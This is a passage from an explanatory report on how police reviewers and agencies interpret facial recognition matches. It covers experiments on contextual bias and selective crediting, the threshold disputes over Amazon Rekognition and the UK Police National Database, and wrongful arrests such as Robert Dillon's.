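| Suspects the person | Accepts 60, rejects 40 | Accepts 70, rejects 30 |
| Does not suspect the person | Accepts 10, rejects 90 | Accepts 100, rejects 0 |

Rejecting a "no match" means continuing to treat the person as the culprit, so the reviewer can pursue innocent people while seeming cautious for rejecting 130 of the 200 matches (65%). Among the innocent people, the reviewer pursues 33 of the 100 who were already under suspicion and only one of the 100 who were not. The system had correctly returned "no match" in 27 of those 34 cases.

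The reviewer also loses most of the new information the software could add. The software correctly identifies 90 people whom the reviewer did not suspect, and the reviewer discards 81 of those identifications.

If the reviewer is quicker to suspect people of one race or from one neighbourhood, the wrongful investigations will fall mainly on them. A bias test of the software would not reveal this, because the software is equally accurate in both rows. An audit that counted only how often the reviewer rejected a match would not reveal it either.

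### A criminal record beside the photograph

The best evidence on irrelevant information in face searches comes from the other half of the Towson University study, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. Confidence scores had no clear effect on whom people chose in the half that tested them. For the context task, Stewart and Kukucka showed 148 people a surveillance image of a Black man suspected of robbery and, as before, three candidates who were presumably innocent lookalikes. The researchers randomly gave each candidate a different life history.

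| Description of the candidate | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of those who chose a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of similar crimes, recently paroled | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| Already in prison when the crime happened | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the US Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

Of the 84 people who chose someone, 43 chose the man with similar convictions, 22 the man in prison and 19 the man from the Coast Guard. Chance would rarely produce a split this uneven (p = 0.002). The evidence that the descriptions changed how the faces looked is weaker. The overall difference in ratings narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), though the difference between the man with similar convictions and the man from the Coast Guard was significant (p = 0.028).

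The record of similar crimes raised the average rating by only 0.39 points but more than doubled the number of people who picked that man, so it may have affected their decisions more than their perception of likeness. Participants had to say who had committed the crime, and some may have reasoned that a convicted robber was a likelier culprit than a former coastguard. That is a defensible guess about guilt, but it is not evidence that two photographs show the same man. If a reviewer lets the record influence the match and an investigator later cites the same record as further evidence, the record counts twice. Stewart and Kukucka warn about this kind of double-counting.

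The prison description should have cleared its candidate, but participants chose him slightly more often than the man from the Coast Guard. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed he had been in prison but not when, and so took it as a sign of guilt. This is plausible because most participants had failed the attention check. The result is therefore poor evidence that people disregard an alibi they have understood.

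The study has other limits. The participants were members of the public recruited online, not police reviewers, and they judged only one probe in this task. The real culprit was never among the candidates, so the study could not measure whether a criminal record also leads people to the right person. All the faces were Black in this task and white in the score task, while 69% of participants were white. The descriptions may have changed people's choices because a story is more persuasive than a number, or because people find faces of another race harder to compare and so rely more on other information, but the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

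Stewart and Kukucka think their results understate the problem, because real systems search far larger databases and return closer lookalikes, often on much longer lists. Research in other forensic fields gives this some support. According to their review, irrelevant information influenced fingerprint examiners more when the prints were difficult. In Dror and Charlton's 2006 study, examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after the researchers led them to believe the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

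Another experiment in the review more closely resembles the situation of a detective who already suspects someone. In 2009, Charman and colleagues showed mock investigators a computerised facial composite of a criminal and photographs of four suspects. The investigators thought the composite looked most like whichever suspect two eyewitnesses had supposedly implicated, although the researchers had picked that suspect at random. Professional experience may not help, since a 2019 study found that misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as students.

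All of this is evidence of contextual bias. To show selective crediting, an experiment would also have to vary whether the system's output matched what people already believed.

### Racial differences in how people use risk scores

Ho and colleagues cite four works on selective crediting, all about criminal justice. One is Alex Albright's unpublished study of bail decisions in Kentucky.

Court records alone can rarely prove selective crediting. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) cites research showing that white judges in Florida gave Black defendants harsher sentences than white defendants who had committed the same crime and had the same score on the state's sentencing formula. Those judges might have credited a high score more readily when the defendant was Black, or they might have been harsher towards Black defendants even without a score. To tell which, researchers need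 to know what the judges would have decided on their own.

Green and Chen's experiment had a control group for this purpose. They asked 554 people online to estimate the risk that defendants would be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. Each participant judged 25 defendants from a pool of 500 real cases. Everyone saw a short profile that included the defendant's race, and one group also saw an algorithm's risk score, which did not use race. For each defendant, the researchers calculated:

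influence = (*t* − *c*) ÷ (*r* − *c*)

Here *c* is the average risk estimate from people who saw no score, *t* is the average from people who saw it, and *r* is the score itself. If *c* were 40%, *t* 52% and *r* 60%, the influence would be 0.6.

When the score was lower than the control group's estimate, its influence on participants was about 0.6 for defendants of both races. When the score was higher, it influenced participants significantly more for Black defendants (0.68) than for white ones (0.54).

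The practical effect was small. Higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white ones. This difference was significant when the researchers treated every prediction separately, but not when they compared averages for each defendant. They also inferred bias from the pattern of answers and did not measure what each participant believed about race, so the study does not show directly that people credited scores because the scores confirmed a stereotype.

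Participants also set risk above the algorithm's score in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. But once Green and Chen accounted for age, criminal history and other characteristics, race was not significantly related to these increases. Participants were adding risk for past arrests and convictions, which the score had already counted and which were more common among the Black defendants. An officer who adds a candidate's criminal record to a similarity score is adding information the score does not include, but both habits could place extra suspicion on the same people.

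*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) repeated the main finding in a larger experiment, in which 1,156 people judged 40 defendants each, with the score presented in five ways. In all five, scores above the baseline estimate had more influence for Black defendants than for white ones, and the difference was significant in three. When the score was shown as a plain number, the influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. That gap of 0.38 is much wider than the 0.14 in the first experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain even among similar participants doing a similar task.

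The gap was smallest, at 0.07, when people made their own prediction before seeing the score. This comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers measured influence in that group against each person's own first answer, and in the other groups against the average answer of people who never saw a score. Comparing people's departures from the score avoids this problem. These were 2.3 percentage points higher on average for Black defendants than for white ones when the score was shown as a plain number, and 0.6 points higher when people predicted first. Predicting first therefore seems to have reduced the disparity, at least among members of the public judging defendants on paper.

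### Evidence that points the other way

Other research on algorithmic advice has found no such effect, or the opposite one. From 2011, Kentucky required courts to use a risk assessment in all pretrial release decisions. According to Green and Chen's summary of the main evaluation, this had no effect on racial disparities. Judges may have made little use of the tool, which would have limited its effect on disparities in either direction. It recommended release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back.

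Experiments on teacher evaluation have tested both over-trust and selective crediting. Participants showed no sign of over-trusting an algorithm's prediction that conflicted with other evidence, but they tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This tendency was about the same whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. An agency that replaced its software with a human adviser could therefore keep the same bias.

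Child welfare workers have done better. Over four years, workers used a risk score to help them screen calls and decide which cases to investigate. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 9%, but would have been 20% if the workers had followed the algorithm alone. Workers said they had looked at the whole case and allowed for the algorithm's limitations. A separate analysis of such a tool found that workers overrode it at similar rates across racial groups, and that introducing it neither widened nor narrowed disparities.

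The difference may come from what people knew. Child welfare workers could use case details that the score left out. Green and Chen's participants knew little beyond race, gender and what the algorithm had already used, so they had few good reasons to depart from its prediction. A face reviewer who sees only two photographs and an arrest record seems closer to those participants, though nobody can infer the size of the bias from that similarity.

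Judges can also have good reasons to depart from a risk score. Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that many government decisions balance reducing risk against other goals. A face reviewer has no comparable reason to treat the same similarity score differently for two suspects.

### What would show selective crediting of face matches

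The risk-score experiments show that people can use an algorithm's advice unequally, and the Towson study shows that irrelevant facts can affect whom people pick from a candidate list. Neither shows that reviewers accept a face match more readily when it confirms a suspicion, or when the suspect is of a particular race. Stewart and Kukucka themselves call for research on whether race changes these biases.

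Researchers could test this directly by showing reviewers the same pairs of faces and randomly varying whether the reviewers have a reason to suspect the person and whether they see a "match" from the system or no answer. The hypothetical figures below show how often reviewers might accept a false pair.

| What happens | Not suspected, no answer | Not suspected, "match" | Suspected, no answer | Suspected, "match" |
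|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual bias only | 20% | 35% | 30% | 45% |
| Selective crediting as well | 20% | 35% | 30% | 60% |

With contextual bias alone, suspicion adds 10 percentage points whether or not the system gives an answer, and the "match" adds 15 points for everyone. If there is also selective crediting, the "match" adds 15 points for people who are not under suspicion and 30 for people who are. An experiment without the two groups that get no system answer would show a difference between people under suspicion and others in both cases, so researchers could mistake one bias for the other.

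The test should also include "no match" answers, because a reviewer may do more harm by ignoring them than by accepting wrong matches, as in the example of the 400 cases. Running the test separately for Black and white faces would show whether suspicion has the same effect on both. The test would also need reviewers of different races, since people generally find faces of another race harder to identify.

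### Choosing the output before anyone reviews it

Selection can also begin before there is a candidate list. A detective can decide which frame of a video to search, how to edit it and when to stop searching. If those choices depend on whom the search returns, even a reviewer who compares the final result fairly will see only the output the detective kept.

Suppose a detective wrongly suspects a man whose photograph is in the gallery, and each version of the probe has a 5% chance of putting him on the candidate list. If the detective tries ten versions and the results are independent, the man has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of appearing at least once. Versions of one picture would tend to return similar people, which would lower that figure, but an edit that makes the probe look more like the suspect would raise it.

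A detective with no suspect in mind can make a similar mistake by searching the list for someone who plausibly fits the crime. If 2% of the people in a gallery have a record that seems to fit, a list of eight strangers has about a 15% chance of including at least one of them. A list of 200, the length the NACDL affidavit reports for the New York police, has about a 98% chance. The detective may feel that the face match and the record support each other, even though a list that long would nearly always include someone with such a record.

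Police practice allows both mistakes, since officers have edited probe images and some departments have run several algorithms on one picture. New York police searched with a celebrity's photograph instead of the suspect's because an officer thought the two looked alike, so a high score showed that the candidate resembled the celebrity. These practices let officers keep searching until a favoured suspect appears, but they are not evidence that officers do so.

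Repeating a search can also be good practice. If a blurred frame returns no convincing candidate and a clearer frame becomes available, the officer should search with the clearer one. The risk is that an officer will keep searching until a result confirms the suspicion, then stop. Someone who sees only the last search cannot tell whether this happened.

In an interview with the American news site Grid, *Can police use facial recognition as probable cause?* (2022), Garvie said that face searches had no protection against an analyst's motivation to find a match, or against the influence of a candidate's arrest history. She said an analyst might even be swayed by whether someone "looks guilty". Removing the arrest history would not prevent analysts from being swayed by appearance. According to Georgetown Center on Privacy & Technology's *A Forensic Without the Science*, faces themselves carry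 biasing information, such as demographics and expressions, so it may be impossible to remove the risk entirely.

Garvie also told Grid that US police typically do not disclose these searches to the defence. A defendant who does learn of the search that produced their name would still need the record of every earlier attempt, including edits and rejected candidates, to find out whether police had kept searching until they got the answer they expected.

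## How organisations configure and staff the same system differently

Many user errors depend on decisions that managers made earlier. For example, a detective can keep searching until a favoured suspect appears only if the agency allows repeated searches and nobody checks the log. The organisation also sets the threshold and the length of the candidate list, and decides what appears on the screen. It chooses the reviewers, their training, the time they get for each search and what happens to them after a mistake.

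### How individual errors become a pattern

A setting shared across an agency pushes all its reviewers in the same direction. If they each followed their own habits, some would name too many people and others too few, and these errors would partly offset each other in the agency's total. People are readier to accept a match when it is labelled "same person", so an agency whose screens call every candidate a "match" might make all its reviewers too accepting, and hiring more of them would not help.

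Penalties could have the same effect. Suppose a wrong lead costs a reviewer *W* in criticism from supervisors, and a missed match costs *M*. A reviewer who wants to keep criticism to a minimum should accept a candidate only if the probability of a true match is above:

p = W ÷ (W + M)

If supervisors treat a wrong lead and a missed match as equally serious, the reviewer should accept anyone who is more than 50% likely to be the right person. If supervisors are four times as harsh about wrong leads, the threshold rises to 80%. If they complain mostly about unsolved cases, and so treat a missed match as four times as serious, it falls to 20%. Two equally skilled reviewers in different agencies could therefore disagree about a candidate who is 60% likely to be right, with each responding sensibly to their own supervisors.

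The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others. Laboratory tests show that the threshold changes how many non-matching faces reach the reviewer, and experiments show that labels, time and the choice of reviewer affect decisions. Penalties plausibly affect decisions too, but researchers do not seem to have tested this on police reviewers.

Outsiders also know little about how agencies set up their systems. In their 2021 evidence to the UK Parliament, White and colleagues said researchers did not know how police use facial recognition, although police had been using it for nearly a decade. They added that US police forces were not keeping records of their searches or auditing them, citing a report by the US Government Accountability Office among other sources.

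### Amazon's 99% threshold

The best-known example of an agency departing from a vendor's advice involves Rekognition, an image-analysis service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Rekognition gives each pair of faces a similarity score from 0 to 100. According to AWS's customer guide, *Rekognition face matching*, the customer decides whether two faces match, using a threshold, human judgement or both.

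The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, used Rekognition to compare pictures of suspects with its mugshots. It ran as many as 20 searches a day, according to emails obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and cited in Willamette Week's *Amazon Sold Powerful Facial Recognition Software to the Washington County Sheriff* (2018).

In July 2018, the ACLU tested Amazon's Rekognition on photographs of the 535 members of Congress, and the system wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon blamed the confidence threshold used in the test. In a post excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, the company said that the default of 80% suited general use but not public safety, and recommended 99% wherever accuracy was important. In another statement about the same test, it had advised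 police to use at least 95%. *About Face*, by the US watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, criticised Amazon for changing its account.

Amazon gave a similar answer in January 2019, when researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that Rekognition performed poorly at classifying women of colour. A reporter then asked the sheriff's office, Amazon's only publicly known police customer, whether it followed the advice to use a 99% confidence threshold. Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon’s Face Recognition Tool Undermined by Its Only Known Police Client* quotes a spokesperson's reply, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold."

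Route Fifty (2017) had earlier reported that the office's software identified alleged criminals "with no less than 80 percent accuracy", which does not quite fit this answer. The office may have started with Amazon's default threshold of 80% and later removed it. Either way, the article seems to have confused a similarity score with accuracy.

By 2019, the office's system returned the five most similar faces, however low their scores. Business Insider, summarising a *Washington Post* investigation, reported that deputies did not see the scores. Some deputies searched with sketches of suspects. Amazon told the *Post* that using sketches was within its rules but that it expected police to "pay close attention to the confidence of any matches" made this way, which deputies could not do without seeing the scores.

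The office told Gizmodo that it never considered the results "matches". The software provided leads, people identified the suspects, and office policy prohibited enforcement action based solely on a lead. An anonymous source who knew the system said that scores were not used in any decision, so a threshold had no purpose. One of the office's slides showed a correct identification with a score of 96.03, which a 99% threshold would have hidden.

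This explanation justifies using a threshold below 99%, but not going without one. A list of five different people contains four strangers when the search succeeds, and five when the wanted person is not in the gallery. If half of 1,000 searches were for people not in the gallery, deputies would have to reject at least 4,500 strangers. Hiding the scores may have stopped deputies from being swayed by a high number, but it also kept them from telling when all five candidates were poor matches. The ban on acting on a lead alone could prevent an arrest, but it would not stop a deputy from investigating the wrong person.

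Amazon also weakened its own advice. Its documentation allowed lower thresholds when more candidates were useful, as in a search for a missing person, and a spokesperson said it was not irresponsible for police to use the product without the 99% threshold. Amazon declined to say whether it tracked customers' thresholds. It said it had worked with the office on "best practices", including the use of confidence levels, while the office said Amazon had given its investigators no direct training. Amazon therefore helped design a system that did not follow its published recommendation.

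Ho and colleagues use this case as their main example of institutional shift and expect that a department following Amazon's advice would perform quite differently. This is plausible because a 99% threshold would have returned many fewer faces. The case shows that an agency can depart completely from a vendor's advice, but it is unclear how much this changed the results, because there was no other known police customer to compare with the sheriff's office and nobody published how often its leads were right.

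The arrangement ended on 10 June 2020. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon said it hoped the pause would give Congress time to write rules. The Washington County Sheriff's Office suspended its programme indefinitely that day and withdrew its policy, according to its *Summary of WCSO and Jail policy changes with public interest or impact*, which runs to August 2022 and does not mention a restart.

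Amazon has kept the moratorium in place well beyond the first year, and the AWS guide to the October 2024 version still states that police may not use the face-matching functions in criminal investigations. Whether Amazon has complied is disputed. After the US Department of Justice disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that it had not relaxed the moratorium and that the service has many functions unrelated to matching faces. In a UK lawsuit, former employee Charles Forrest alleges that Amazon sold the service to UK law enforcement (Biometric Update, *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*). Amazon denies letting police use its face comparison.

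### The dispute over Britain's national database

The British dispute was about the threshold the police themselves set for the Police National Database. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised it in 2024 to reduce bias, then returned it to its previous level the following month.

The National Physical Laboratory's results show why the council acted. The table gives the laboratory's figures for searches where the person was not in the gallery, so every face returned belonged to someone else.

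| Threshold | Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Wilding and Boffey reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings, a ratio that comes from the 0.80 threshold. At 0.70, the ratio falls to about five, but the gap widens from 10 to 57 percentage points. A lower threshold can make the bias look smaller as a ratio while exposing many more Black women to a wrong match. The people at risk are those in the gallery, who usually belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe.

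Raising the threshold further creates a different disparity. At 0.90 there were no false positives for any group, but the software found 98% of Asian people who were in the gallery, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office has said that the software, at the police's setting, finds over 99% of people who are in the gallery. In the laboratory's tests, it found 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 99.5% at 0.75. If the Home Office was relying on those tests, the setting was probably no higher than about 0.80. The racial differences were statistically significant at that threshold.

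Police wanted the old threshold back because, according to council documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". But the documents also record that the higher threshold had significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex.

How much the forces lost by raising the threshold depends on how many of the removed results included the right person. Suppose police pictures were as good as the laboratory's and the new threshold was 0.85, at which the system found 97.4% of the people in the database. Raising the threshold cut the share of searches that returned anyone from 56% to 14%, so at most about 14.4% of searches could have been for people in the database. In every 200 searches, the change would have removed 84 results, and fewer than one of those would have included the right person.

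But police pictures are often much worse than the laboratory's. Suppose instead that 30% of searches were for people in the database, and that the old threshold found all of them but the raised one found only 40%. Then 36 of the 84 lost results would have included the right person, and the forces' complaint would have been justified. Police could find out which case is closer to the truth by comparing the lost results with crimes they later solved, but they do not appear to have published such a comparison.

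The database holds about 19 million images, roughly 100 times as many as the test gallery, so the same threshold would probably produce more false matches in police searches than in the laboratory.

The Home Office defended the system by saying that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. Council documents stated that, as of November 2025, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches. But the laboratory did not test whether reviewers correct the software's bias. Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match. Pete Fussey, who had studied the London trials, told them that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

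The forces noticed immediately that many more of their searches returned no candidates under the higher threshold. The lower threshold harms people whose photographs appear on candidate lists for crimes they did not commit, and they would rarely find out. This may help explain why the forces' complaints reversed the decision so quickly.

Not all the public bodies that might have spoken for those people knew about the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the previous week, over a year after the police chiefs. The APCC, which represents the police and crime commissioners who oversee forces in England and Wales, said the police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. It accepted that there was no evidence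 of harm in any individual case but said this was "more by luck than design".

In December 2025, the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that police could use at settings with no significant demographic variation, and that operational tests would begin early in 2026. A better algorithm would make the threshold easier to choose, but someone would still have to set it, and with poor images a strict setting could again leave the forces with fewer leads.

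### Who reviews the match and what it counts for

Organisations also differ in who reviews the results and in how much a match allows staff to do.

| Organisation | Who judges the match | What a match is used for |
|---|---|---|
| UK forces using the national database | A trained operator, then the investigating officer | Directing further inquiries, not as evidence |
| Washington County Sheriff's Office, until 2020 | Deputies and investigators | A lead that cannot justify enforcement action by itself |
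| US Immigration and Customs Enforcement | Immigration officers | Identifying people and determining their immigration status |
| Rite Aid pharmacies, 2012–2020 | Shop staff | Confronting customers and sometimes making them leave |

In England and Wales, investigators send pictures to an operator trained to use the software, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition*. An operator who does not work on the case has less reason to hope for a particular result. The investigating officer's second check is weaker because the officer already knows the operator's conclusion and may be swayed by it as much as by a computer's answer.

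The sheriff's office in Oregon instead spread its searches among many officers. Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies* reported over 1,000 searches in a year by more than 150 officers, or roughly seven each. They also used searches to identify unconscious suspects and people who refused to give their names. An officer who runs seven searches a year gets little practice, although the Sydney passport officers had years of practice and did no better than students. It may matter more that investigators who search their own cases already have a theory and can selectively credit results that fit it. No study has compared the two arrangements on the same searches, so the advantage of a separate operator is plausible but unproven.

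An officer searching on a phone can start with a much better picture than CCTV provides. In the National Physical Laboratory's tests, the software ranked the right person first for 1,133 of 1,135 phone photographs of volunteers posing indoors and outdoors. The officer can also ask the person for a name or an identity document. But the officer may be under pressure to decide quickly, and a person who moves or turns away will produce a worse picture than a volunteer who keeps still.

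US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses face searches both to identify people and to determine their immigration status, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A face match can help establish a name, but determining status is harder because it also depends on the record attached to that name. An officer could match the right face and still reach the wrong conclusion if the record is out of date. If the match is wrong, the officer may attribute a stranger's record to the person being questioned. The federation warns that such a mistake could lead to the detention or deportation of a US citizen.

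Suppose an immigration agency's searches identify the right person 99% of the time, and 98% of the records show that person's current status. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 3% of searches, or 300 in every 10,000, will give officers the wrong person or an incorrect record. Officers could catch some of these errors by checking documents, but only if the agency lets them trust a document over the match.

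Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists reports that false matches led staff to confront customers, expel some of them and, in one case, search an 11-year-old girl. It attributes the mistakes partly to poor training and low-quality photographs. The company had also installed the technology mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, later banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years.

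A shop has less opportunity than a detective to correct a wrong match. A detective can look for other evidence before approaching anyone, but a shop assistant who waits may lose the chance to prevent a theft. The match may lead directly to a confrontation, so the photographs and the staff's training matter more. Even without changing its software or its reviewers' accuracy, a shop could reduce the harm from wrong matches by having staff watch a matched customer and act only if they see a theft.

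The table describes stated policies for the police and reported uses for the other organisations. Officers may not follow a written policy. The Georgetown Center on Privacy & Technology found that US police had used face matches as probable cause for arrests despite assurances that they would not.

### What training covers

An agency can call a reviewer "trained" after teaching them to operate the software, follow the rules or compare faces. These are separate skills, so someone who knows how to submit a search may still be unable to tell two strangers apart.

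Every user of the UK's national database receives training from the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales. The Home Office says the police also reissued their guidance after the bias results to remind users of the manual safeguards. This reminder might make reviewers more careful, but it would not improve their ability to compare faces.

Rekognition users in Oregon had less help. Amazon gave the sheriff's office documentation and technical support, but an analyst in neighbouring Clackamas County wrote that the documentation was "very lacking or wrong", according to emails cited by Gizmodo. Poor documentation could leave officers unsure what a score means, although nobody has shown that it caused a particular error in either county.

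White and colleagues wrote that some training improves face comparison in the laboratory, but that an agency gains more by recruiting people who are already good at it. They also warned that commercial courses are often ineffective, even when trainees rate them highly. Agencies should therefore test reviewers on pictures like those in their own cases to see whether they make fewer errors after a course, rather than rely on attendance records.

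Even excellent training does little good if an agency rushes its reviewers through long lists, because trained examiners lose their advantage without enough time.

### Why different results do not prove institutional shift

An agency with more wrong matches than its neighbour may have worse settings or less able reviewers, or it may simply have harder searches. The AWS guide gives the example of two systems that check selfies against passport-style photographs. One unlocks phones using clear, well-lit selfies, and the other opens a building using blurrier pictures from a doorway camera. Their error rates would probably differ even if both organisations used the software perfectly.

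The mix of people an agency searches for can also have a large effect. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the results of searching different mixes of probes against the same gallery, with the same software and threshold of 0.70. In all the searches below, the person in the probe was not in the gallery.

| People in the probe images | Searches that return somebody | First-ranked candidates who are Black women | First-ranked candidates who are white men |
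|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each group | 34% | 37% | 4% |
| Same mix as the census | 15% | 15% | 16% |
| Same mix as police arrests | 13% | 9% | 29% |

An agency with the first mix would get wrong candidates more than twice as often as one with the last mix, even with the same settings. Anyone comparing their totals might conclude that the first agency's staff were careless. The laboratory notes that the mix of probes can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does.

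Software is another possible cause. British forces use products from NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. Two agencies with the same product may also have different versions of it. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec said that later versions were more accurate and much less biased than the one in the national database. That is the vendor's own claim, but it is a good reason to check the version before blaming the reviewers.

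Live facial recognition results are hard to compare over time, even within one force. In London's early trials, when the threshold was 0.55, identity checks confirmed only about one alert in five as correct. In 2024–25, when the threshold was 0.6, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts (99.5%) were correct, according to POST. The improvement cannot be attributed to the higher threshold alone, because the software, cameras and watchlists may also have changed.

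An officer who believed every alert would have been wrong about most of them during the trials but right about nearly all of them in 2024–25. Because the same habit would have produced such different error rates, an agency's error rate alone cannot show how well its officers judge matches.

The same difficulty arises within a single company, Rite Aid, where regulators found higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. The algorithm may have been less accurate for those customers, the photographs may have been worse, or staff may have checked matches less carefully. Rite Aid was responsible for its use of the system in all three cases, but only the last would be a difference in how people interpreted the output.

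The change to Britain's national threshold is easier to interpret because the forces, the algorithm and the database stayed the same. The types of case may have varied from month to month, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop in possible matches, so the threshold almost certainly caused most of it. The published figures give the number of possible matches but not how many were right, so it is still unknown whether the change made police identifications more accurate.

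## How a possible match becomes an arrest

Many US police agencies have a written rule that a face match is only an investigative lead. Officers should find corroborating evidence before they ask for an arrest warrant, and a judge should issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person committed the crime. The lead may pass from an analyst to a detective, a witness, a prosecutor and a judge, and sometimes from one agency to another. At any step, someone can pass on the name but leave out the reasons for doubt.

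The arrest of Robert Williams in January 2020 was the first US case to attract wide attention, although police had already arrested at least two other men after wrong matches in 2019. A trained examiner for the state of Michigan had picked Williams from hundreds of photographs that the software returned. According to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), she later testified that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern" and the thickness of his lips and cheeks. The similarities may well have been real, since the software had selected him for looking like the thief. The psychologist Ryan Fitzgerald notes in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (2026) that the probe image was poor, that the matching photograph came from an expired driving licence, and that the security guard who then picked Williams from a lineup had not witnessed the crime.

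### Whether police follow the lead-only rule

The best evidence on this comes from the same Washington Post investigation, published in January 2025. Reporters identified 75 departments that use facial recognition by searching government contracts and media reports and by making public records requests. Of these, 40 shared records of cases in which a search led to an arrest. Records from 17 departments had too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23 departments, 15 across 12 states had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, this broke the department's own policy.

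A department counted toward the two-thirds if it had made even one arrest without corroboration, so the result does not show what share of arrests lacked it. The 23 departments were also not a random sample, and they are a tiny fraction of the 3,100 police departments that Clearview AI has told potential investors use its product. Departments that keep good records and share them may be more careful than the rest, or media reports may have led the reporters to departments with known problems. The review therefore cannot give a national rate, but it shows that the rule often fails to stop these arrests.

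The Washington Post did not count an officer's own comparison of the photographs, or a witness's choice from a lineup, as independent evidence. Some officials reject that standard. In Florence, Kentucky, police had made four arrests without independent corroboration. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, told the Post that he trusted officers to "use common sense and available methods". One of those arrested pleaded guilty, and the other three cases were still pending. An uncorroborated match can be right, but an officer who compares the probe image with the candidate's photograph is mostly repeating the software's comparison, and untrained people do this poorly.

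Police can also follow the rule. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators used facial recognition but also gathered phone location data and social media posts. A phone's location can contradict a face match, so it is much better corroboration than another look at the same face.

### What each recipient knew in the Dillon case

On 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon for it, though he lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and Dillon is suing.

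The fullest account is the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which Dillon's lawyers filed in July. It contains one side's allegations, and the lawyers make several of them "upon information and belief", meaning they believe them but do not have direct proof. These include most of their claims about what the search report left out. The table summarises their account.

| Handover | What the recipient got | What the recipient did not get |
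|---|---|---|
| Jacksonville Beach police to the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | Phone pictures of a screen playing the footage | The original recording |
| Sheriff's office to the detective | "A 93% match on facial features" | The other candidates and their scores, a warning about image quality, and the lead-only warning |
| Police to the witness | Six photographs, including Dillon's | Any other face chosen for its likeness to the man in the footage |
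| Detective to the prosecutor and judge | The 93% match and the witness's choice | Dillon's denial, his scar, where he lived, the results of a licence plate search, and the fact that the suspect was a regular customer |

The detective, Scott O'Connell, had the footage but sent neighbouring agencies the phone pictures, in which the suspect's face was shadowed and turned away from the camera. James Walters, a sergeant at the sheriff's office, ran the search. The 93% figure comes from O'Connell's notes on the sergeant's email. It was a similarity score, not the probability that the man was Dillon. Without the rest of the candidate list, O'Connell also could not tell whether Dillon stood out, as he would if the next candidate had scored 70 but not if ten others had scored 92. The ACLU says there is no sign that O'Connell asked.

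It is uncertain which system produced the match. In June, the ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* said it was the statewide system run by the Pinellas County sheriff. The July complaint no longer names that sheriff as a defendant and says only that Walters used a facial recognition database. The uncertainty matters because the Jacksonville Beach policy covers only the Pinellas system.

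O'Connell phoned Dillon on the day he received the result. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. He recalls O'Connell replying, "I'm convinced it's you." The lawyers allege that O'Connell never recorded the call in the case file.

In January 2024, O'Connell asked for licence plate reader records. They showed neither of Dillon's two vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This did not rule him out, since cameras can miss a car and he could have travelled another way. The restaurant manager's statement was harder to reconcile with Dillon being the suspect. She had told O'Connell that the suspect was a regular customer, which would be very unusual for Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away.

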